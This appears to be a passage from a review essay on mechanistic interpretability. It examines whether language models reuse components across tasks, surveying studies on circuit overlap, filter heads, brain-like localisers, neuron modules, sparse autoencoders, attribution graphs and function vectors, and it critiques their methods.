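The two circuits share 25 of their 32 heads, or 78%. Four of the others (three inhibition heads and a negative mover) are only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers are only in the colour circuit. The total depends on a cutoff, since Merullo and colleagues counted only the 2% most important heads at each stage of the path patching.

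To see whether any two tasks would overlap this much, the researchers analysed two more. One was to give a plausible end year for an event that began in, say, 1732. Only 3 of the 18 components in its circuit also belong to the name circuit. The other was to name the capital of a country, and 4 of the 16 components in its circuit belong to the name circuit. These are shares of a single circuit, whereas 78% is a share of both circuits combined. Measured the same way, the overlap for Colored Objects would be 25 out of 28, or 89%.

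The model answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly. It always answered with one of the three colours in the question, so it could find the candidates but often chose the wrong one. In the name task, inhibition heads help the model choose between candidates. The same heads were active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the correct one, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's performance.

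Merullo and colleagues therefore tried to make these heads behave as they do in the name task. At the final position, they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

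These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because Merullo and colleagues used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers was almost certain to help. The effect on the mover heads, further along in the network, is more interesting. If the inhibition heads act on them as they do in the name task, the mover heads should now attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours did fall, by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the correct colour held steady or rose. Their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured these effects only on questions that the model had already answered correctly.

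The repair is much better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, which does not show that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that tasks relying on different features within one head will still share that head. The repair tested what the heads do. Merullo and colleagues used a causal relation they knew from sentences about names to predict how particular heads would respond in questions about colours. The mover heads could easily have ignored the change, which would have cast doubt on the claim that the circuits work alike without reducing the overlap.

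Even so, the repair shows only what the inhibition heads can do in the second task. Without it, they made the model slightly worse at that task. Strictly speaking, the model reuses the mover heads and the heads that detect repetition. The inhibition heads' connection to the mover heads works in both tasks but normally helps in only one.

The result is also weaker in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output were the same for both tasks, but in GPT-2 XL none were. Several of the heads from the name task still behaved as mover heads when GPT-2 XL answered questions about colours, but they were no longer among the most important. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths, so two similar tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

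### Tests in larger models

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of reuse in a much larger model. They studied how Llama-70B, which has 80 layers, picks out the item in a list that meets some criterion, such as being a fruit. They found a set of attention heads whose queries at the end of the prompt represent the criterion and whose keys represent what each item is, so the heads attend to the items that match.

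To test this, they saved these heads' queries from a prompt that asked for the fruit in one list, and patched them into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit from the second list. The two lists had no items in common, so the patch could not have carried over the answer itself. Across many such pairs, the model chose the item that met the patched criterion 86% of the time, and 80% of the time when nothing in the first list met that criterion.

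Sen Sharma and colleagues located these heads using only object categories, but the same heads worked almost as well for people's professions (84%). They worked less well for the countries of landmarks (58%) and people's nationalities (50%), and hardly at all for words that rhyme (4%). Patched criteria also transferred well between languages and between list formats. The heads also allowed a simple kind of composition, in which adding the query vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time.

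Ablation showed that the model depends on these heads. On basic selection questions that the intact model answered correctly, disabling 79 of the heads, under 2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%. Disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Heads identified using one selection task mostly worked on the others too, including choosing the first or last matching item.

But some tasks that seem to need the same operation barely use these heads. After Sen Sharma and colleagues disabled the heads they had located, the model could still count matching items with 90% accuracy and check whether a match was present with 99% accuracy. Putting the question before the list almost eliminated the effect of patching. With the question first, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that match, so at the end it only has to find the mark. Planting a mark on the wrong item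 made the model choose that item. A person would probably describe both versions as the same task, but the model mainly uses a different mechanism for each.

This is strong evidence for a component with a specific function, and the failures help define its limits. But the tasks all involve lists, so reuse across them is a more modest finding than reuse across tasks as different as code and conversation.

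Other recent work covers more varied tasks, but its evidence is less direct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whose combined output grows as a sentence approaches a required length. Patching showed that the model stores the target length at particular tokens, whether the prompt states it or the model has to infer it from earlier strings of equal length. The researchers then built probes from the attention output of the layer containing these heads and ran them on ordinary text. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, the ends of cells in text tables and the line breaks in haikus. These are plausible places to count down, but the examples were hand-picked, and a probe's response doesn't show that the model used the heads there.

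Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses a general addition mechanism to work out what month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might have expected it to move six steps round the circle instead.

Studies that compare whole circuits tend to find partial sharing. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares the parts of 13 models that matter most for arithmetic in digits and in words. On average, only about 15% of the combined set was common to digits and English. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75), which fits the idea that reuse helps a model to generalise. *Weight Patching* (2026) finds that six instruction-following tasks have a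 similar overall organisation but share only some of their heads and neurons.

A head shared across tasks may not do the same job in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B three numbered facts about which points in a small graph were connected, and asked about one of them. They then added a vector to an early layer to switch the task from reading fact 1 to reading fact 2, or the reverse, without changing the written question. Both models switched their answers in all 512 cases where the two facts called for different ones. The heads' responses also changed. In one late head in Gemma, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points when the task switched to that fact.

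This need not count against reuse. "Reports fact 1" would be a poor description of the head's job, but "passes on whichever fact the question is about" might fit both cases. Filter heads are similar, since the same heads select fruit or vehicles depending on the query. Another of Mohapatra and Bassett's results is harder to reconcile with reuse. In versions of the two models with extra training on graph tasks, they made the same change to one head's output in two contexts. A later head responded 40% to 53% more strongly when the fact could affect the answer. Even a complete description of what the first head does would therefore not be enough to predict its effect, which also depends on the state of the rest of the network. When they switched the task and then restored either of two late heads to its original output, this undid at most 1.6% of the change in the models' preference between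 the answers, so most of that change must come through other parts of the network.

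## The view that components are large regions, like areas of a brain

If a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, as Mohapatra and Bassett found, single heads may be too small to study alone. On another view, a network divides its functions among large groups of units, perhaps one for language and another for arithmetic, and researchers can map these groups much as neurologists mapped the brain. Such a map would be useful even if nobody understood the wiring inside each group. Neurologists can predict, without tracing individual neurons, that damage to certain areas of the left hemisphere will impair speech but spare logical reasoning.

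"Region" has to mean something different in a language model, though. An area of the brain occupies a physical place, but the neurons in an MLP layer have no neighbours, and shuffling them along with their weights would leave the network's outputs unchanged. A neuron's layer is the closest thing it has to a location. A region of a language model is therefore a set of units, possibly scattered over many layers, and findings about it depend heavily on how researchers choose the set.

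### Branches in image networks

In some image networks, the architecture sets the boundaries between regions. The designers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, split its first two layers into two branches that could not exchange information, so that each could run on its own graphics processor. During training, detectors for black-and-white edges and textures became concentrated in one branch and detectors for broad patches of colour in the other. *Branch Specialization* reports that the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they train on photographs of places instead of objects.

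InceptionV1 has branches throughout most of its depth. In one layer, all 30 of the neurons that detect curves and related shapes are in a branch containing only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 10²¹. However, that branch also has larger filters than its neighbours, which might explain the grouping if large filters suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the previous layer contains similar features and also has a branch with large filters, but that branch specialises in colour and has no curve detectors.

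Voss and colleagues also asked whether branches create these groups or only expose them. In versions of InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no branches, they measured the size of every connection between neurons in the two layers. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, so the two types tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second pattern seemed to be spatial frequency, or how fine a detail the neuron detects. This suggested that a layer with four branches would divide by frequency as well as by colour. They built a small model with four branches, and it divided roughly this way. This result is better evidence than the tiny probabilities because the prediction could easily have failed.

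The pattern is much weaker in AlexNet's later layers, which also have two branches. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters there instead of one overall split, and could not be confident that the clusters were more than noise. They found clear specialisation in later layers mainly where a branch makes up a small part of its layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports further examples from InceptionV1's later layers.

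All of this evidence concerns what neurons respond to and how they connect. Voss and colleagues did not remove a branch to see which abilities the network lost. A branch full of curve detectors may have no function beyond those of the individual detectors.

### A localiser borrowed from neuroscience

Transformers have no such branches to suggest where one region ends and another begins. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with the cortex, and they use functional localisers to deal with it. To find the language areas, they scan people reading sentences and then lists of made-up words. The visual areas respond to both, so they cancel out when the two scans are compared, leaving the areas that respond more to sentences.

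AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models:

1. Run the model on sentences and on lists of non-words, and record how strongly each unit responds.
2. Select the units whose responses differ most between the two.
3. Set those units to zero and measure how well the model does on language tasks.
4. Do the same with an equal number of random units.

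Zeroing the selected units significantly impaired the models' language performance. The units' activations also predicted human brain recordings better than those of random units did. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' university, reports that they studied 18 models and also found units that mirror two other brain networks. One is the theory-of-mind network, which people use to reason about what others believe and want. The other is the multiple-demand network, which is active in many difficult tasks, including mathematics and logic.

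The comparison with random units is weaker than it looks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that a few neurons in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Storing these values less precisely can ruin the model's output. A search for large differences in activation is likely to select such neurons, while a small random sample will mostly miss them. The selected units could therefore do more damage than random ones without being specific to language. A better control would use units with equally large activations and also check whether abilities such as arithmetic survive.

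Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the other two networks in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, and it did badly. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. To find theory-of-mind units, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that misrepresents the current scene. Both kinds of story involve outdated information, but only the first involves a mind. To find multiple-demand units, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In separate tests, they then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most, the 1% that responded least, and a random 1%.

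Zeroing the most responsive units did not harm performance significantly more than either control. On one set of mathematics problems, zeroing the *least* responsive units did the most damage. The units picked out by the arithmetic localiser mattered more for questions about beliefs than those picked out by the theory-of-mind localiser. The localisers used narrow contrasts, and Jamaa and colleagues suggest broader ones, so a better localiser might still work. But the results show that a unit's response to a kind of input is a poor guide to whether the model needs that unit to handle such input.

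Looking for components narrower than a whole network seems to help. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating the neurons most associated with verbs changed the word's part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. But groups of neurons that matter for verbs or nouns are much narrower than a language area.

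### Modules without labels

A localiser can only find functions that researchers thought to look for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by sorting neurons and texts at the same time. They recorded the activations of MLP neurons in three Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on thousands of prompts. For each neuron *i* and text *j*, they calculated *A*ᵢⱼ, the average size of the neuron's activation over the text's tokens, rescaled so that neurons with large and small activations were comparable.

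Their algorithm divides the neurons into *K* groups *U*₁, …, *U*_K and the texts into *K* groups *S*₁, …, *S*_K. Each module is one group of neurons paired with one group of texts. The algorithm looks for the division that maximises the product of two quantities:

- ξ = the average of *A*ᵢⱼ over all pairs in which the neuron and the text belong to the same module
- *B* = *K* / Σₖ (1 / (|*U*ₖ| |*S*ₖ|))

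The first quantity is high when the neurons in a module respond strongly to that module's texts. The second, *B*, is a harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, and it prevents the algorithm from putting nearly everything in one module. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules with 50 of each give *B* = 2,500, while a module with 90 of each and another with 10 of each give *B* ≈ 198. The uneven division would need an average activation more than 12 times as high to have the higher product. Starting from a rough division, the algorithm moves each neuron to whichever module gives the highest product, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

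Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with five standard clustering methods. Theirs scored highest on the product, as expected, since it was designed to maximise it. In a more independent test, a simple classifier used only the average activation of each module to sort texts into seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, it classified 82.4% of new texts correctly. The same classifier reached 79.1% with modules from the best standard method, so ordinary clustering captures most of the same information.

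The modules look neatly separated partly because the method requires it. Every neuron must belong to exactly one module, even if it contributes equally to three, and the researchers choose the number of modules, *K*. Yu and colleagues report a hierarchy of functions, in which a programming module found with *K* = 10 splits into separate modules for debugging and software systems with *K* = 20. But a larger *K* would produce finer divisions whether or not the model had such a hierarchy.

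It is also unclear whether the modules correspond to functions. Yu and colleagues named them by giving a language model the texts that activated each one most and asking what these had in common. In one example with five modules, the descriptions included "Short, Direct Queries", non-English text, creative writing and programming problems. Several of these are kinds of prompt, and a short query could require almost any ability. Yu and colleagues also report no ablations, which could have tested whether the model depends on these modules.

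### Tasks that share a brain network

The most ambitious comparison with the brain, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), starts from the effect of neurons on the model's output. It tests six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. Eight tasks involve language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty involve formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. In humans, each of these four domains relies on a different brain network.

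Every task consists of pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Patching millions of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so Han and colleagues estimated the effect of each with attribution patching:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of change in the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original question and 1 on the altered one, and each unit adds 0.2 to the logit difference, its score is 0.4. A neuron therefore scores high only if its activation differs between the two questions and affects the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

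They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, recovered the four domains fairly well. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and late layers, though each domain used mostly different neurons there. Language also had many neurons in the early layers.

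To test causation, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and, during another task, replaced their values with those they would have had on the altered version of the question. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. Replacing the values of neurons selected for language tasks had the most specific effect. It reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The result was weakest for social reasoning (7.9 points against 2.0), where the difference was not statistically significant.

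These are the best results so far for the view that models have something like brain areas, but several details make them less striking. Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of all the same-domain pairs, and many of its tasks are closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. The interference also supplies evidence for the wrong answer, in addition to removing a neuron's contribution. When Han and colleagues instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages in one model, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The effects on other domains were even smaller, so the neurons still matter most within their own domain, but the model can mostly do without them.

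Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain why they grouped together. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the meaning of their prompts, which recovered the four domains much less accurately than clustering by neurons did. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which failed most of the reasoning tasks, and found that only the language tasks grouped together. But GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a question, so attribution patching had little to detect.

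Neither check rules out the possibility that neurons are shared within a domain because its answers are similar. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where a neuron that only makes numerals more likely could be important for addition, division and number sequences. Some of the shared neurons may therefore play no part in reasoning. Testing arithmetic questions with "yes" or "no" answers would help to show whether the neurons are shared because of the reasoning or the answers.

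The match with the brain is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscientists have not tested many of these tasks in brain scanners, so they assigned tasks to brain networks according to what each network generally does. Still, the study weakens one explanation of why brains have specialised areas, which is that keeping most neurons quiet saves energy. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference instead. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require reasoning about motives and bullet trajectories at once, and learning about one should not damage what the model knows about the other.

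Looser comparisons with the brain give mixed results. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* finds that features in two small Gemma 3 models form networks with communities and highly connected hubs, as in the cortex. Many networks have these properties, including some with no cognitive function, so the finding is weak evidence of brain-like regions. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems, and compares their more distributed organisation to that of bird and small mammal brains.

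### Looking for a language region

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). The human brain uses different areas for each. The paper predicts that models that succeed at real-life language use will need a similar division, whether designers build it in or it emerges in training.

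Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", using words like "ever" correctly, naming the category that roses belong to, and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks were Wang and colleagues' name task, Colored Objects, tracking which object is in which box, giving a plausible end year for a war, and naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with those from an altered prompt.

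If models had a single language region, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with the rest. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. The largest overlaps were in narrower groups. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43. The name task, Colored Objects and box tracking averaged 0.27, which supports the connection Merullo and colleagues had found between the name task and Colored Objects.

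Hanna and colleagues tested whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because the model has to read the question. They used two tasks that contain no ordinary language, simple sums and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones about as much as before (0.09 on average).

Hanna and colleagues got a more favourable result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it preserved. A formal circuit typically preserved 11% on another formal task, and a functional circuit 14% on another functional task, but circuits tested on tasks from the other group preserved only 1% to 5%. When they clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. They concluded that models have no unified language region like the brain's, but that formal tasks may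 share some mechanisms. The figures are consistent with that, although a circuit that preserves 11% of the performance on another task lacks most of what that task needs.

### What the disagreement turns on

Han and colleagues report a brain-like division and Hanna and colleagues mostly do not, but their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. One reason is how much of the model they count. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with the top 5% of neurons, and the gap between domains narrowed sharply:

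| Study | What it counts | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | top 0.1% of neurons | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Han and colleagues | top 5% of neurons | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Hanna and colleagues | connections needed for 85% of performance | 15% (formal), 11% (functional) | 11% |

Some narrowing is inevitable, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The similarity between the last two rows may also be partly a coincidence, because one measures neurons and the other measures connections. But it fits a simple explanation, in which the neurons with the strongest effects are fairly specific to a domain and depend on a lot of machinery that many domains share. Researchers would then see much less separation into regions when they count everything a task needs than when they count only the strongest neurons.

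The size of the units also matters. Hanna and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as a single part in their main analysis, and every MLP belonged to every circuit. Language and physical reasoning could use entirely different neurons in the same MLP, and this analysis would still count that MLP as shared. When they used finer units, overlap was low between nearly all tasks, including formal ones. Those units were the individual numbers in each part's output, whereas Han and colleagues counted neurons inside the MLPs.

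Other differences are harder to assess. Han and colleagues used much larger models that were also trained to follow instructions, and specialisation might increase with ability. Three of their eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", which probably raises the overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this narrower kind of sharing, but claiming a region for agreement is more modest than claiming a region for language. Running both methods on the same models and tasks would resolve much of this uncertainty.

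It would not settle whether the groups are functional components. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. The shared neurons may not form a common core either. Subject–verb agreement could share some neurons with pronouns and others with plurals, with no neuron important for all three. "Language" also covers a range of tasks rather than one specific job. The present evidence supports the existence of groups of neurons that matter more for some kinds of task than for others. Each group could easily consist of many small mechanisms like those circuit researchers study.

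### Recall layers and reasoning layers

Another kind of map divides the model by depth, with some layers used for recalling facts and others for reasoning about them. Yu and colleagues found that their module for "Information Retrieval" and direct queries had the most neurons in layers 1 and 2 of the 3-billion-parameter model. Neurons for programming peaked at layer 23, and those for mathematics and physics at layers 15 and 32. They concluded that retrieving information needs only the lower layers, while mathematics and code need deeper ones.

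The counts show only where neurons respond strongly to a group of texts. If those texts are mostly short requests, early neurons may be responding to short requests in general, so the analysis doesn't show that the model looks up the requested fact in layer 2.

The circuits of Hanna and colleagues provide a more direct test, because one of the tasks, naming a country's capital, is close to pure recall. The circuit for that task includes the MLPs of every layer, as does the circuit for choosing a plausible end year, which requires comparing numbers. Neither task is confined to a band of layers, though some layers may matter more for one than for the other. In several architectures, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do find that parts of the middle layers jointly carry information that none carries alone, while early and late layers hold more duplicated information. This difference concerns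 how information is spread out, and both recall and reasoning could involve either pattern.

To show that a model has separate recall and reasoning layers, researchers would need a double dissociation, in which disturbing one set of layers harms recall but not reasoning, and disturbing the other does the reverse. This is difficult to obtain in a transformer because the later layers depend on what the early ones add to the residual stream, so severe damage to layer 2 will harm almost everything the model does. Patching can also fail to show which layers perform recall. If a researcher replaces the early activations for "France" with those for "Italy", the model will probably answer "Rome" whether it looks up capitals in layer 2 or in layer 20, because the patch changes the country before the lookup happens.

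## The view that components are shared representations

Swapping "France" for "Italy" in an early layer changes the answer because later layers read what is in the residual stream, regardless of what put it there. Some researchers take this as a clue that the components a network reuses are patterns of activity in a common format, which many of its parts can write and many others can read. Similarly, a photo editor and a web browser that share no code can exchange pictures because both handle the same file format.

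The residual stream makes such a format plausible. If several heads add the same direction whenever a text implies Texas, a later MLP that responds to that direction can respond to the output of all of them. Without a common format, the model would have to learn facts about Texas separately for each source. The 2026 claim about working memory belongs to this view because it concerns J-space, a set of activation patterns.

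### How researchers find the patterns

A pattern has no place in the network to identify it by, so researchers need a fixed procedure for finding it. One such procedure is to train a sparse autoencoder, which tries to rebuild an activation vector *x* from a few directions out of a long list that it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small language models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes much the same design:

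- *c* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where *c* lists how active each feature is and σ is a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero
- *x̂* = *W*_d*c* + *b*_d, where each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction
- loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α Σ|*c*ᵢ|

The list usually has many more features than *x* has dimensions, so there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. The last term of the loss penalises total activity, so training favours descriptions with less of it. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, for example, a single feature at strength 1 gives the same vector as its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. Both descriptions rebuild *x* exactly, but the last term is α for the first and 3.24α for the second. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting features are the units the network uses.

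A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point and doesn't show how they lead to the next ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs from sparsely active features. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method:

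1. Substitute the transcoder, here with 30 million features, for the model's MLPs. Keep the attention patterns from the real run, and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
2. For a single prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is called an attribution graph.
3. Remove the unimportant features and connections, and group similar features by hand.
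4. Suppress or replace groups of features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

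The fourth step matters most, because the graph describes the substitute network. A LessWrong post on cross-layer transcoders reports that, in a toy model whose workings were known, a transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step paths that produced the same output. The sparsity penalty can encourage this. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

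### Addition in texts that contain no sums

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together the routes give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, but the graph shows a different method.

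Lindsey and colleagues worked out what such features respond to from 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They then found the 6-and-9 feature active in texts that nobody would call arithmetic problems:

- In a table of astronomical observations, a period starts at minute 6. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.
- In a business table, costs rise by about $9,000 a month, and the model has to continue from $26,880 to $35,820.
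- A citation gives volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The feature might have been active in these texts by coincidence, so the researchers tested its effect on the year predicted in the citation. They replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for two numbers ending in 9. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the year should then end in 8, and the model did change its prediction from 1995 to 1998.

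This comes close to meeting the definition of reuse. The feature has a precise function, which was identified on ordinary sums and predicted the result of an experiment on a very different kind of text. However, the experiment covers only one citation, and the only evidence for the two tables is that the feature was active. It is also unclear how the model detects that a citation calls for addition and how it selects the numbers to add.

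The output of an addition feature can also serve more than one purpose. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", but they also activate features that represent 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. Other features that respond to the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger. This account comes from an attribution graph, so it is more tentative than the result for *Polymer*.

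Lindsey and colleagues found a broader case of sharing when they asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language of the answer. Synonym features taken from an English prompt made the model produce a synonym in all three languages. But the features had to be about four times as strong as in the original prompt to take effect, which pushed the model well outside its normal range. Of the 27 features the researchers counted as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three graphs, so the languages seem to share more of their features than of their circuits.

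### Tasks as vectors

The antonym features resemble an earlier discovery, the function vectors of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A function vector represents a whole task, such as "give the opposite", and can make a model perform it in a prompt that doesn't mention it. Todd and colleagues extracted these vectors from GPT-J, a model with 448 attention heads, as follows:

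1. Run the model on prompts that demonstrate the task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and choose the ten heads with the largest average effect.
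4. For each task, add up the average outputs of those ten heads. The sum is the function vector.

They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a new prompt. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The accuracy of the largest model they tested, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures leave out questions that the model gets wrong even with ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

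The vector seems to do more than make a set of likely answers more probable. Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same 100 words as the original vector, but it reached only 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original. Adding the real vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that intermediate layers have to act on it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well without them. The vector seems to select an ability located elsewhere in the network, much as calling a function by name in a program runs code stored elsewhere.

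If tasks share a format, it might be possible to combine them by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried to make a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

This gave 60% accuracy, better than the vector extracted from examples of the task (15%) or the examples themselves (32%). But the same method reached only 7% on the task of giving the opposite of the last word, where examples gave 25%. Some tasks evidently can't be split into "which item" and "what to do with it" and then recombined by addition.

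Later work has cast doubt on how common the format is. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found them nearly at right angles. In one example, where the model had to give the opposite of "salty", a vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket.

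Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. Vectors from these heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. In general, they transferred between formats better than function vectors did, but function vectors had stronger effects in their own format. In each of four models, the top 20 heads of the two kinds had at most 4 in common. The representation that best fits the idea of a common format is therefore not the one that mainly drives the model's answers.

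A function vector can be general in one respect and narrow in another. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that written instructions and worked examples rely on largely different mechanisms, with some overlap. But Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, report that in three models, a vector for translating from English into one language also improves translation into others.

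### Parts of a program

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested for reuse in code generation, where results are easy to check. A request for code can specify a function (such as adding up a number's digits), a programming language and a strategy, here either recursion or iteration. They asked whether a model represents these three separately.

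Each prompt was a description of the program followed by a standard ending. After the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the parts of the description that specified the task, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the ending. They tested 26 models, and the ones best at programming still produced a good deal of working code.

The stored state, *Z*, consists of the keys and values at the positions of the ending, which are what attention heads use when they copy from those positions. The hypothesis is that it is roughly a sum:

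*Z* ≈ *Z*₀ + *Z*(function) + *Z*(language) + *Z*(strategy)

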